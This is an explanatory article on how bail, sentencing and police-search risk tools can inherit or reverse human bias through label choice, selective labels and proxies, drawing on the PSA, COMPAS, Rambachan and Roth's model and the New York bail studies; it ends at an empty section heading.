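# Bias learned from human decisions in bail, sentencing and recidivism prediction

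## How a court risk tool learns from past decisions

Courts and parole boards often make decisions that depend on what they expect a person to do next. Soon after an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. An American judge can release the defendant without conditions, release them with conditions such as supervision, set money bail, or order detention (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025, *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*). Because the law still presumes the defendant innocent, the judge mainly considers whether they will come back to court and stay out of trouble until then. At sentencing, after a conviction, the judge also weighs punishment and deterrence. A parole board later decides whether a prisoner may leave before the sentence ends.

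A risk tool gives these officials a risk score, which is a number or category that estimates how likely someone is to miss court, be rearrested or reoffend. One widely used American tool is the Public Safety Assessment, or PSA, which the philanthropy Arnold Ventures developed for bail decisions. The judge receives two scores from 1 to 6, one for missing court and one for a new arrest, and a flag if the risk of an arrest for violence is high. The PSA does not recommend release or detention. Each court system writes its own table matching scores to release conditions, according to *About the Public Safety Assessment* by APPR, the organisation that helps courts adopt the tool.

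COMPAS, a commercial product of Northpointe (now Equivant), began as case-management software for corrections departments and later spread to sentencing. Its scores, from 1 to 10, rank a person's risk against a comparison group of offenders and do not directly estimate the chance of a new crime. Northpointe's *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012) explains that a person who scores 4 looks less risky than 60% of the group and riskier than 30% of it.

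Such tools are common, and courts are still adopting them. Liu and colleagues cite a 2019 estimate that over 60% of Americans live in places that use them. Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah use the PSA statewide, and APPR's *Implementing the PSA* lists counties in California, North Carolina and South Dakota that adopted it in 2026. The Dutch probation service, however, stopped using a tool called OXREC in February 2026, at least for now, after inspectors found that the software had been miscalculating since 2018. The service had used it when advising courts, in about 44,000 cases a year according to DutchNews.nl's *Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks* (2026).

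### From old cases to a score

Ray, an invented defendant, is 22, and police have arrested him for shoplifting. He has one misdemeanor conviction and another charge still pending. He missed a hearing last year, and a judge then issued a warrant.

To build a tool that can score Ray, a developer starts with a large table of past defendants, with one row for each case. Each row holds inputs, the facts the model uses to make a prediction, such as age, charge and prior convictions, and a label, the recorded result the model has to predict. *Criminal Justice Data Used to Develop the Public Safety Assessment* reports that the PSA's developers began with 1,515,051 cases and 960 possible inputs. They kept the 746,525 cases in which the defendant was released at some point before trial, and eventually narrowed the inputs to nine. They also tested facts that staff can learn only by interviewing the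 defendant, but dropped them because they did not improve the predictions.

A statistical procedure then sets the weights. The PSA's developers used logistic regression, which works with odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Suppose, with invented figures, that 30% of past defendants with a recent missed hearing missed court again, against 15% of those who had no missed hearing but were alike in every other input. The odds are 0.30/0.70, or 0.43, for the first group and 0.15/0.85, or 0.18, for the second. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of about 2.4. Christopher Lowenkamp, one of the PSA's two creators, told Stanford Law School (2019) that the team rounded its odds ratios to make scoring easier, so the 2.4 in this example would become two points.

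If a pending charge and a prior conviction are worth one point each, Ray has four points toward his score for missing court. A table converts those points to a score on the six-point scale; say Ray's is a 4. In the data behind the real PSA, 31% of people with a score of 4 missed court, compared with 10% at the bottom of the scale and 40% at the top. Even in the top category, most people turned up. From the score, the judge learns only how often past defendants with records like Ray's missed court.

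In *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019) distinguish two algorithms in this process. A "trainer" fits the weights to the old cases, and a "screener" applies those weights to Ray. People choose which result the trainer learns to predict, which inputs it uses and which sample of cases it learns from. Kleinberg and colleagues locate the danger of human bias in those choices.

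### Predicting the judge or predicting the defendant

The choice of label matters most here. A decision label records a human decision, such as bail denied or months of prison imposed. An outcome label records what the person did after release, or what officials recorded the person as doing. Given the same inputs, a model trained on decision labels estimates whether judges detained people like Ray, while a model trained on outcome labels estimates whether people like Ray missed court.

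APPR's *How the PSA Works* defines the PSA's labels, the outcomes it is meant to predict, as a missed hearing to which the court responded with a warrant or something similar, and a new arrest, whether in custody or by summons. For its general recidivism scale, COMPAS used a new misdemeanor or felony offence within two years of the assessment. Neither of these tools, the two main American instruments, was developed to predict a detention or a sentence. Critics often say that court algorithms are "trained on judges' decisions", which is wrong about both tools if it refers to the label.

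Researchers have trained some models on labels that record judges' decisions, in order to study judges. *Man and Machine*, a review of the field by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), describes several. Such a model estimates what a judge would decide in a given case, and researchers can compare that estimate with what happened to real defendants.

The loose claim is still partly true, because the decisions of judges, police and prosecutors also reach the PSA and COMPAS, though indirectly.

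### How human bias gets in

When the label is a judge's past decision, a model can learn the judge's bias directly. Suppose judges detained Black defendants more often than white defendants with the same charge and record. A model that reproduces this gap will match the old decisions better than one that doesn't, so training favors it. The usual worry is bias inheritance, meaning that the model is harsher to a group the more biased past decisions were against that group.

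An outcome label avoids direct copying, but a judge still stands between the defendant and the label. Nobody can observe whether a person in jail would have missed court. This is the problem of selective labels: outcomes exist only for people whom a judge released. It is the reason the PSA's developers could use only about half of their cases. (Stanford Law School adds that incomplete records also cost them some.)

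Missing half the data matters because judges don't release people at random. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that a judge may react to things no database holds, such as an expression of remorse or a gang tattoo. If judges are harsh towards one group, release only the members who make an excellent impression, and those few behave well, the records show a low failure rate for the group. The model then rates the whole group as safe, including the people who made no such impression. This shift from past harshness to leniency is called bias reversal. Selective labels can therefore bias a tool in either direction, and nobody can tell which from the released cases alone.

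Police and prosecutors also affect the label. Many crimes lead to no arrest, and police also arrest people who have committed no crime, as The Appeal's *Risk Assessment* stresses. Label bias arises when the gap between record and conduct differs between groups. For example, two neighbourhoods might each have 1,000 released defendants, of whom 200 commit a new offence. If police catch half of the offenders in one neighbourhood and a quarter in the other, the records will show rearrest rates of 10% and 5%. A tool trained on those records will rate people from the first neighbourhood as twice as risky for identical behaviour. More data of the same kind would make the tool's estimates more precise without correcting this error.

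Dyevre and Shahvaroughi put more trust in missed hearings as a label, since these depend less on how many officers patrol where. That seems right, though the PSA's definition counts an absence only if the court acted on it. If one judge issues a warrant and another just reschedules, the same absence counts as a failure to appear only in the first courtroom. People also miss court without fleeing. The Appeal mentions some who were homeless, had nobody to mind a child, or forgot.

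Earlier decisions also come back as inputs. Of the PSA's nine inputs, only age is free of some official's judgment. The others record charges, convictions, missed hearings on which a court acted, and a past sentence to incarceration. The *Public Safety Assessment Scoring Manual* (2022) shows how much can hang on a prosecutor's handling of an old case:

- A person in a diversion programme that began before any charge has no pending charge. A person whose prosecution is merely deferred does have one.
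- Violent convictions count by charge, even when they all stem from one incident. Three convictions from a single fight put a person in the top category for that input, where one conviction would have left them in the middle.
- A missed hearing counts even if the court later dismissed the case.

COMPAS uses the same sort of history. One of its scales counts how often officials found a violation of probation or parole, or revoked it, and the *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* notes that agencies apply different thresholds for this. COMPAS also uses age at first arrest. The guide describes a 51-year-old, first arrested at 33, whose violence score is 3 despite several arrests for violent offences. If he were 25 and first arrested at 16, the score would be 8. Most of that increase may well be the true effect of youth, which strongly predicts violence, but the age at which a teenager is first arrested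 also depends partly on where the police are.

A biased input does less harm than a biased label when it is paired with an accurate label. If old convictions do little to predict who misses court, for example, training gives them a small weight. This safeguard fails when arrests are both the input and the label, because heavier policing of a group raises both its recorded past arrests and its recorded later arrests.

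Finally, bias can enter once the tool is in use, because officials can override its recommendations and may not do so evenhandedly. In Santa Cruz County, California, Human Rights Watch found that judges agreed with 84% of recommendations to detain but 47% of recommendations to release, The Appeal reports. In Virginia, where a tool recommended which offenders could avoid prison, Stevenson and Doleac found that judges' departures from its recommendations were associated with longer sentences for Black offenders. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, who recount the study, suggest bias against an out-group as a possible reason. Overrides can also affect later versions of a tool, because when a judge detains a defendant against its recommendation, the data used to retrain it will contain no outcome for that defendant.

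### Why deleting race is not enough

The instruments that courts use leave out race, but race still affects their scores through inputs correlated with it, known as proxies. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that Black defendants in American data tend to be younger than white defendants, and youth raises the risk score for a new arrest. A postcode can reveal even more about race than age does.

OXREC, the Dutch tool, had no input for ethnicity either, but it did use a neighbourhood score and the person's income. The Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid concluded in *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* (2026), its report on the probation service, that both could lead to discrimination against people with a migration background. The legal scholar Gijs van Dijck had warned in 2020 of the danger of ethnic profiling. The service judged that there was no discrimination, so it took no steps to measure it.

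Removing every proxy is hardly possible, since almost anything that predicts arrest will differ somewhat between groups. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that including race can even be better than leaving it out. Their example is college admissions. If teachers write weaker recommendation letters for Black pupils of equal ability, a model that includes race can detect that these pupils go on to earn better grades than others with similar letters, and can correct for it. A model without race can't make that correction. American anti-discrimination law generally aims to prevent such use of race, though Kleinberg and colleagues call its position on this example unclear. The example also depends on college grades being a fair measure. If the label is rearrest and the police are the source of the bias, adding race may lead the model to learn the bias more precisely.

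### What "biased" can mean

People who call a tool biased may mean any of three things, and it is easy to prove one and claim another.

Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 defendants, and that if everyone were released, 300 people in group A and 200 in group B would miss court. A judge with perfect foresight who detained only those people would jail 30% of group A and 20% of group B. This violates demographic parity, which requires that both groups receive favourable predictions at the same rate, whatever the facts of their cases. Yet the judge has treated nobody differently from a comparable person in the other group. Kleinberg and colleagues likewise argue that, in law, a gap alone does not settle whether anyone discriminated.

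Suppose a judge detains 150 of the 300 people in A who would miss court, but only 50 of the 200 in B. That is 50% of the group in A and 25% in B, although all of them would have behaved the same way. The judge is treating people with equal misconduct potential differently, which comes closest to what most people mean when they call a judge biased. Misconduct potential means whether a defendant would miss court or be rearrested if released, even if no one knows the answer.

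Statisticians also use "bias" to mean an estimate that is systematically too high or too low. OXREC had this fault. The inspectors estimated that about 21% of cases would have been in a different risk category, usually a higher one, if the software had worked as intended. Such errors can arise without prejudice and still affect one group in particular. Tools that ignore sex tend to overestimate women's risk of reoffending, because women reoffend less than men with similar records. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* helped start the dispute over COMPAS, which was largely about which comparison to use to judge bias.

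### Using chance to compare judges

Comparisons between defendants should hold their potential for misconduct equal, but researchers can't observe it for anyone in jail. They get around part of this problem by using courts that assign cases to judges almost at random. Over many cases, each judge in these courts sees much the same mix of defendants, so if one judge detains far more people than another, the difference comes from the judges.

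The comparison also helps estimate how some jailed defendants would have behaved if released. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants, and 18 of them miss court. A strict judge in the same courthouse releases 70 of every 100, and 10 miss court. The lenient judge's 20 extra releases led to 8 extra missed appearances, so about 40% of the defendants whom only the lenient judge would release would miss court. Repeating the calculation for each racial group shows whether judges apply the same risk threshold to both. This method assumes that the lenient judge would have released everyone the strict judge released. If the two judges worry about different kinds of defendant, the difference between their results doesn't describe a single group of people.

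Even the lenient judge detained 10 of every 100 defendants. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe how researchers test a range of assumptions about what these defendants would have done if released. The share of all defendants who would miss court if released is 18% if all 10 would have come, and 28% if none would have. More cases from these two judges will not narrow that range.

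## New York police searches: when bias is copied and when it is reversed

"Bias in, bias out" is the usual summary of what happens when a developer trains a model on prejudiced people's records. In the 1980s, a British medical school with far more applicants than places built a program to sort them, using files from years when the staff choosing students were apparently biased against women and people with an immigrant background. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) describes the case and quotes a British medical journal, which said the program was "merely reflecting that already in the system". The paper adds that a system will reproduce bias whether it learns from biased decisions or from a biased sample of cases.

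The medical school's program supports the part about decisions. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (Rambachan and Roth, 2020) shows with a model of police searches that the part about samples is doubtful.

### An officer with two thresholds

An officer who has stopped a pedestrian must decide whether to search for contraband, such as a weapon. The officer judges the chance that the person is carrying contraband from details that will be recorded, including the person's age and race and the time and place of the stop, and from others that won't be, such as how the person behaved.

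In Rambachan and Roth's model, an officer gains 1 from finding contraband and loses c with every search. An unprejudiced officer therefore searches whenever the expected risk of contraband is at least c. A prejudiced officer gets an extra payoff, τ (tau), from searching a Black person, so searches Black pedestrians whenever the risk is at least c − τ. If c is 30% and τ is 20 percentage points, this officer's threshold is 30% for white pedestrians and 10% for Black pedestrians. Economists call this taste-based discrimination, although τ can also represent a misperception.

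A developer who later receives the records can see what each search found, but not what the people who weren't searched were carrying. This is another case of selective labels, in which the decision to search, rather than the decision to release, determines whose outcomes are recorded.

In an invented example, 300 Black pedestrians have records that look identical, but an officer can see that 100 of them have a 5% risk of carrying contraband, 100 have a 15% risk and 100 have a 40% risk. Of the 300, 60 (20%) are carrying contraband. The table shows what the records would contain under each of three officers.

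| Officer's threshold for Black pedestrians | Share searched | Contraband among those searched | Contraband found, as a share of everyone stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% (no bias) | 33% | 40% | 13% |
| 10% | 67% | 27.5% | 18% |
| 0% | 100% | 20% | 20% |

A model trained to predict whether a pedestrian will be searched learns the rates in the "share searched" column. The lower the officer's threshold for searching Black pedestrians, the higher the model's predicted chance that they will be searched, so the model copies the officer's bias.

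By contrast, when a model learns to predict contraband only from completed searches, its prediction for Black pedestrians falls as the officer becomes more prejudiced against them, from 40% to 27.5% and then to 20%. This effect is called bias reversal. If white pedestrians have the same mix of risks, their prediction stays at 40%, because the officer's threshold for searching them never changes. The proof uses the fact that lowering the threshold adds people whose risk is below that of everyone already searched, which lowers the average. Once the officer searches every Black pedestrian, the people searched are no longer a selected group, and the prediction for Black pedestrians is correct.

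The last column covers the case where a developer assumes that unsearched people carried nothing. Rambachan and Roth note that some medical researchers fill in missing labels this way. A more prejudiced officer searches more Black pedestrians, which produces more finds and leaves fewer missing outcomes to record as zeros. The predicted risk for Black pedestrians therefore rises with the officer's prejudice, and the model reproduces the bias.

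Rambachan and Roth prove that, for any combination of recorded facts, the prediction either moves in the direction given by each of the three results or stays the same. They also show that the results hold when the officer makes random mistakes, if those mistakes are unrelated to the unrecorded facts and to whether the person has contraband, and their distribution meets a technical condition. The results differ because prejudice affects different parts of the training data. It changes the labels when the model predicts searches, or when a developer fills in zeros for people who weren't searched. When the model learns only from completed searches, every label is correct, and prejudice changes only which people have labels.

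### Simulating more and less biased police

The public records of New York's stop, question and frisk programme cover over 4 million street stops and more than 350,000 searches by police from 2008 to 2013. These records reflect only the bias that the police actually had, so Rambachan and Roth created other levels of bias by deleting searches from the records.

The researchers kept only searches of Black and non-Hispanic white pedestrians and split them at random into two parts. They fitted a logistic regression on one part to predict contraband from race, age, gender, build, time, place and the officer's stated reason for the stop, such as "carrying a suspicious object". They used it to score everyone in the other part. Then they set a threshold for each race and treated anyone who scored below it as if they had not been searched.

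The bias in each artificial dataset was the white threshold minus the Black threshold. Rambachan and Roth varied the two thresholds so that half of the people always counted as searched, while the Black share of those searches ranged from 80% to 95%. They trained the three kinds of model on each dataset without the officer's stated reason, which stood in for information that the officer sees but the records lack. For each model, they measured what share of Black pedestrians fell in the riskier half of the predictions.

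As the bias grew, that share fell for the model trained to predict contraband using only people who had been searched. It rose for the model that predicted searches and for the one that counted unsearched people as having no contraband.

In the simulation, the results hold with ordinary logistic regression and a finite set of real cases, whereas the proofs assume a perfect predictor. The simulation can't show how New York's officers chose whom to search, because the artificial officers followed the threshold rule by design. Unlike in the proofs, Rambachan and Roth had to raise the threshold for white people whenever they lowered it for Black people, to keep the number of searches constant. A higher threshold makes the white people who are still searched look riskier, and this alone would push Black people down the ranking. Part of the reversal in the simulation may therefore come from changes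 in the predictions for white people.

### From searches to bail

A harsh police officer creates outcome labels by searching people, whereas a harsh judge in a bail hearing prevents them by detaining people. Rambachan and Roth show that reversal also occurs when prejudice produces fewer labels. In their example, a manager hires Black applicants only if they look exceptionally productive. Those hired perform very well, so a model trained on employees' performance favours Black applicants. *An Economic Perspective on Algorithmic Fairness* (Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2020) applies the same reasoning to judges who release Black defendants only at a lower risk than white defendants.

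An invented example shows how much the label matters. Groups A and B each have 100 defendants, half with a 10% risk of missing court and half with a 40% risk. The two halves have similar-looking records, so only the judge can tell them apart. If the judge released everyone, 25 people in each group would miss court, 5 from the safer half and 20 from the riskier half. Instead, the judge releases all of group A but detains the riskier half of group B.

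| What the model predicts | Group A | Group B | Effect on group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detention | 0% | 50% | Inheritance |
| Failure to appear, among the released | 25% | 10% | Reversal |
| Failure to appear, counting the detained as failures | 25% | 55% | Inheritance |
| Failure to appear, counting the detained as appearing | 25% | 5% | Reversal |
| True risk if everyone were released | 25% | 25% | None |

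In group B, 5 of the 50 released defendants missed a hearing, a rate of 10%. If the developer counts the 50 detained people as failures, the rate is 55 out of 100, and if the developer counts them as appearing, it is 5 out of 100. The judge and the defendants are the same in every row, so the rates differ only because of the developer's choice of label.

The last coding in both tables treats a missing outcome as "nothing happened", and it has opposite effects in the two examples. In the search example, outcomes are missing for people the officer left alone. Prejudice reduces the number of such people in a disfavoured group, so the group gets fewer of the zeros that make people look safe. In the bail example, outcomes are missing for people the judge locked up. Prejudice increases their number, and each extra detention adds a zero to group B's record, as though the person had come to court.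 In hiring, a manager's prejudice also adds zeros to Black applicants' record, but zero productivity counts against an applicant, so the model inherits the bias. Predicting the direction of the effect requires knowing whether the harsh decision creates or removes outcomes, and whether the filled-in value helps or hurts the person.

*Evaluating Counterfactual Policies Using Instruments* (2025), which analyses bail judges in New York City, records no misconduct for detained defendants, since a person in jail cannot commit pretrial misconduct. This is correct as a record of what happened. The paper treats the misconduct rate that would follow if everyone were released as a separate quantity that is harder to learn. It would be a mistake to train a risk score on the zeros as if they showed what detained defendants would have done if released.

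### What reversal depends on

Bias can be reversed only when the judge sees facts that the records lack. Suppose the database did distinguish the safer half of each group from the riskier half. A model would then predict 10% for the safer half of both groups. It would have no outcomes for the riskier half of group B, so it could only use the 40% from group A. That would be correct in this example, but group B's own data could not confirm it.

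The same distortion affects medicine, where researchers have studied a version of it since the 1980s. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) describes it in models that use a heart trace (ECG) to predict acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart. If doctors decide whom to test partly from facts outside the ECG, patients tested despite a normal ECG will often be those who worried the doctor for another reason. A model trained on tested patients can then link a normal ECG to higher risk, although the link doesn't hold among untested patients.

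The reversal also requires a prejudiced judge who applies a different threshold to group B but can still judge risk. The judge in the example is unfair to group B but very good at spotting who will miss court. Suppose instead that the judge detains half of group B by tossing a coin. The released half then misses court 25% of the time, like the group as a whole, and the reversal disappears. If the judge misreads group B so badly that the safer half is detained, the released half misses court 40% of the time, and a model trained on outcomes rates group B as far riskier than group A. Rambachan and Roth acknowledge that stereotypes, or less accurate predictions for one group, may lead to different conclusions. That caveat seems to me too simple for courts, where a hurried judge may well know less about some defendants than others.

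Evidence from California suggests that different thresholds are at least common. Gaebler and Goel (2024), in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, analysed 2.8 million police stops from 2022. They reasoned that if officers search one group more often but find contraband on it less often, they are probably applying a lower threshold to it. By this test, 33 of 56 agencies discriminated against Black people and 32 against Hispanic people, and nearly all the other results were inconclusive. The test can mislead if officers find it much easier to judge risk in one group than in another. It also assumes that officers are more likely to search people who look riskier, so it can't establish that prejudice works only through thresholds. Still, when officers search a group often and find little, a model trained on the results can reverse their bias. Trained on search results from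 those 33 agencies, a model would, on the raw averages, rate Black people as less likely than white people to carry contraband.

Rambachan and Roth also assume that the records measure the outcome accurately. An officer who plants evidence on Black pedestrians, or ignores contraband that white pedestrians carry, would violate this assumption. Gaebler and Goel think the California agencies probably recorded contraband accurately. Rearrest is a weaker measure because it also depends on how closely a group is policed. If closer policing doubled the recorded failures among group B's released defendants, their recorded failure rate would rise from 10% to 20%, and most of the reversal would disappear.

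Finally, the model needs data that directly or indirectly identify a person's group. Without such data, a model trained on the released defendants in the bail example would pool 30 failures among 150 people and predict 20% for everyone. The gap between the groups would disappear, but the prediction would still be too low.

*Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) derives a formula in which the bias a model copies from its labels equals the difference in label bias between two groups, multiplied by a measure of how strongly the inputs reveal group membership.

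Court tools leave out race but keep inputs that partly reveal it, which makes the direction of the bias hard to predict. In a hypothetical city, nearly all white people live in the north and nearly all Black people in the south, and neighbourhood is the only recorded fact. Prejudiced officers start searching low-risk Black pedestrians in the north and find little. The model then lowers its prediction for the north, and most of the people who benefit are white. Rambachan and Roth use a similar case to show that removing race can reverse the effect.

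### Leniency as an error

Reversal means that prejudice lowers the disfavoured group's scores, though other differences between the groups may still leave them no lower than everyone else's. The lowered scores can be either more accurate or less accurate than before. In the search example, prejudice brings the prediction for Black pedestrians closer to the truth, while the prediction for white pedestrians remains twice as high as it should be. In the bail example, prejudice moves group B's prediction away from the truth, from 25% to 10%.

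Suppose a court used those bail predictions to detain everyone with a predicted risk above 20%. It would jail all of group A and release all of group B, although the two groups are equally risky. The old judge's unfairness to group B would thus make the tool unfair to group A, without compensating the people the judge had wronged. If the court later retrained the tool on its new cases, it would have no outcomes for group A, because no one in that group would have been released.

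Rambachan and Roth argue only that if a model trained on biased officers' searches is unfair to Black people, a model trained on unbiased officers' searches would be more unfair, because it would be harsher to Black people and would treat white people the same. They don't call the reversed predictions fair. The reasoning also applies to favouritism. If a judge releases members of one group even when their risk is unusually high, the records will include more failures from that group, and a model trained on those records will be harsher to it.

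Attempts to make a model fair can fail when its data cover only people the police chose to stop. Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, also used the stop-and-frisk records. They trained a model to predict whether people suspected of having a weapon were innocent, and adjusted it so that, among people the police had stopped, it wrongly targeted 11% of innocent people in every racial group. When they reweighted the data to match the city's population by race and precinct, the rate was still 11% for non-Hispanic white people, but 14% for Black people, 15% for Black Hispanic people and 20% for white Hispanic people.

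They attribute such gaps to police giving some groups less benefit of the doubt. If officers stop even the members of a group who look harmless on paper, the innocent people in the records will look safer than the group's innocent people in general. A cut-off that wrongly targets 11% of the innocent people in the records will then wrongly target more than 11% of all innocent people in the group.

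Kallus and Zhou's findings are compatible with the reversal result, because they assume that the recorded facts account for who entered the data, which rules out the mechanism behind reversal, and they apply their model to the whole city instead of to people already stopped. For their estimates, they also assume that, within each precinct and racial group, the people stopped resemble everyone else in their other recorded facts, which is hard to believe of the reasons for suspicion. But the findings show that equal error rates in a biased sample guarantee little outside it. A better remedy is to estimate what the missing outcomes would have been. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2025) do this for New York bail cases in *Building Nondiscriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, using the near-random assignment of judges.

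### Mayson's mirror

In *Bias In, Bias Out*, the legal scholar Sandra Mayson (2019) defends the old saying in a different sense. She compares prediction to a mirror held up to the past. If police arrested Black people more often than white people in the data, an accurate model will predict more arrests of Black people. The choice of what to predict therefore matters more than the choice of inputs or algorithm.

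On this view, three popular remedies do not address the source of the problem. Removing race and its proxies makes the tool less accurate without eliminating the disparity. Adjusting the predictions until the groups match produces results that reflect neither the data nor any known reality. Abandoning algorithms leaves the prediction to judges, who also rely on the past, but less precisely and less openly.

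Mayson distinguishes two explanations for a gap in arrests because they call for different responses. One is label bias, as with marijuana arrests, where the developer should find a better label, and the court shouldn't use the prediction if none exists. The other is that the groups really offend at different rates because of unequal social conditions. Changing the tool to remove that gap would make its risk estimates wrong.

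Rambachan and Roth present their result as a contrast to legal writing of this kind, but the two arguments mostly concern different things. Mayson uses "bias in" to mean a gap in how often the predicted event appears in the data, whoever caused it, while Rambachan and Roth mean a prejudiced decision about whose outcomes enter the data. The bail example fits both accounts. The data contain a gap, 25% against 10%, and the model reproduces it, but the gap runs in the opposite direction to the judge's prejudice. A model can therefore match the records accurately and still give a misleading picture of how the court treated people.

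Rambachan and colleagues separate these sources by splitting any difference between two groups' average predictions into differences in the true outcome, in the label's measurement error, and in the model's estimation error. Mayson's two explanations are the true difference and the measurement difference. In the bail example, the true difference is zero. Training on released defendants creates an estimation error of 15 points in group B's favour. Counting the detained as failures creates a measurement error of 30 points against group B, and counting them as appearing creates one of 20 points in its favour.

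Mayson wants courts to respond to reliably measured risk with support instead of restraint whenever possible. That would change who suffers from a reversed prediction. If a high score brought help getting to court, a model that put group B's risk at 10% instead of 25% would direct the help to group A.

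## New York bail judges: a model trained to predict the judge

In the invented bail example, the judge held group B to a stricter standard than group A. This was easy to see because the example gave everyone's true risk, but real court records don't include that for people in jail. To measure how much bias a model learns from real judges, researchers first have to measure how biased those judges are.

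Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, studied 595,186 New York City cases that 268 judges handled between November 2008 and November 2013. Bail hearings usually took a few minutes, over a video link to the detention center. The judge saw the charge, the criminal record and a release recommendation from a six-item checklist that a local nonprofit had developed. The study counts defendants as detained if the judge set bail and they didn't pay it.

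Judges released 76.7% of white defendants and 69.5% of Black defendants. This gap of 7.2 percentage points shrinks to 6.8 in comparisons of cases from the same courtroom and the same kind of shift. The gap doesn't prove discrimination, because the judges may have been responding partly to a real difference in risk. Among the people they released, Black defendants were 6.6 percentage points more likely to miss court or have a new arrest.

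Comparing defendants with similar charges and records reduces the gap to 5.2 points, but this can mislead because the files omit things the judge noticed and include things that may themselves reflect discrimination. Suppose judges treat a drug charge harshly even though it has little to do with missing court, and police bring that charge mostly against Black people. Comparing only people with the same charge would hide the harm to Black defendants.

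Arnold and colleagues therefore compared white and Black defendants with the same misconduct potential, even if their files differed. They call a gap in release rates between these defendants disparate impact, after the American legal doctrine that a practice can be discriminatory because of its effects, regardless of intent. In the leading case, from 1971, a power company required a high school diploma for promotion, although having one had little to do with how well people did the work.

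### Extrapolating to a judge who releases everyone

The method requires the share of all white defendants and the share of all Black defendants who would commit misconduct if judges released everyone. It doesn't require knowing whether each jailed person would have done so.

New York's courthouses rotate judges through day and night shifts, so judges get cases nearly at random. If a judge released nearly everybody, the misconduct rate among the people released would therefore be very close to the average for all defendants.

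No New York judge releases every defendant, so Arnold and colleagues plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people that judge released, separately for white and Black defendants. They fitted a curve to each set of points and extended it to a release rate of 100%.

In the earlier example, the strict judge releases 70 of every 100 defendants, 10 of whom miss court, and the lenient judge releases 90, 18 of whom miss court. Their failure rates are 14% and 20%. A straight line through those two points reaches about 23% at full release. From the counts alone, the rate could be anywhere from 18% to 28%, so the extra precision comes entirely from assuming that the line continues beyond a 90% release rate.

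New York had 268 judges to fit the line to, and some had release rates above 90% after an adjustment for courtroom and shift, so the line required less extrapolation. A straight line puts average risk at 33.8% for white defendants and 40.0% for Black defendants. Arnold and colleagues used a more flexible curve for their main estimate, which follows the most lenient judges more closely and gives 34.6% and 43.6%. The curve makes discrimination harder to find, because a wider gap in risk explains more of the gap in release rates.

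With these two averages, the citywide figures are enough for a rough version of the calculation:

| Per 1,000 defendants | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Released | 767 | 695 |
| Released, then committed misconduct | 204 | 231 |
| Would commit misconduct if everyone were free (estimate) | 346 | 436 |
| Release rate among those who would commit misconduct | 59% | 53% |
| Release rate among those who would not | 86% | 82% |

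The fourth row is the second divided by the third. The last row is the same ratio for everyone else. In that group, judges released 563 of 654 white defendants and 464 of 564 Black defendants. Judges released white people at a higher rate in both rows, so differences in risk can't account for the whole gap.

To get a single number, the method averages the two gaps:

Δ = (1 − μ)Δ₀ + μΔ₁

Here μ is the share of all defendants who would commit misconduct, about 39%. Δ₀ is the gap in release rates among people who would not commit misconduct (3.8 points before rounding), and Δ₁ is the gap among people who would (6.0 points). The formula gives about 4.7 points of the raw 7.2-point gap. The study's own estimate, which also adjusts for courtroom and shift, is 4.2 points of 6.8, or 62% of the gap. To close it by releasing more people, New York's judges would have had to release about 2,609 more Black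 defendants a year.

### Could the curve be wrong?

The estimate depends on extending a curve into a range where there are no judges. To test this extrapolation, Arnold and colleagues predicted every defendant's misconduct from the recorded facts, including those detained, and then extended the curves without using the predictions for detained defendants. The extended curves came close to the true averages, though for white defendants the true average fell just outside the margin of error.

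Better evidence comes from dropping the curve and assuming first the best and then the worst about the people in jail, as with the two invented judges. For judges who release about 90% of defendants, this method puts the discrimination estimate between 4 and 7 points. For the estimate to be zero, Black risk would have to be 51.6%, given white risk of 34.6%. That 17-point gap is almost twice the largest gap that any of the curves produced.

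The adjustment for time and place is a weaker part of the analysis. It assumes that a judge who is lenient in one courtroom or month is also lenient in others. When the researchers relaxed this assumption for time as well as place, the estimates stayed similar but became too imprecise to rule out zero.

Label bias probably makes the estimate too low. If police are quicker to rearrest Black defendants who offend, the records overstate the difference in risk, and too much of the release gap looks justified. New York law required judges to consider only whether a defendant would return to court, and counting only missed hearings in the analysis gave similar results.

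### Which judges, and why

About 87% of the judges released white defendants more often than Black defendants with the same misconduct potential. The gap varied a good deal between judges and was smaller among those who were newly appointed, were lenient or saw a larger share of Black defendants. It also tended to persist, as a judge's gap in the first half of their cases explained about 29% of the differences between judges in the second half. A model trained on all the judges together could therefore copy their shared tendency while averaging out much of the individual variation.

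The gap could come from judges applying a lower risk threshold to Black defendants, like the police officer with two thresholds. It could also come from statistical discrimination, in which a judge applies the same threshold to everyone and holds accurate beliefs, but treats individuals according to their group's average risk or has worse information about one group. To separate the two causes, Arnold and colleagues fitted a model in which judges differ both in their thresholds and in how well they assess risk. They found that both causes contributed to the gap.

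They also found that judges had less precise information about Black defendants, which on balance helped those defendants and reduced the gap. A judge who is unsure about someone relies on the average, and the average defendant is safe enough for most judges to release.

An earlier paper, *Racial Bias in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Yang, 2018), tested whether judges in Miami and Philadelphia used different thresholds for white and Black defendants. It compared defendants whom judges only just decided to release. If judges use one threshold, both groups should commit misconduct equally often. The paper found that the white defendants committed misconduct more often, which means judges accepted more risk when releasing them. The test can't measure all discrimination, because a judge who uses one threshold can still produce a racial gap through statistical discrimination.

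The simplest form of that test also assumes that judges are equally good at assessing risk within each racial group. This looks false in New York, where judges with similar release rates had quite different misconduct rates among the people they released, so some were much better than others at choosing whom to release.

### A copy that beats the original

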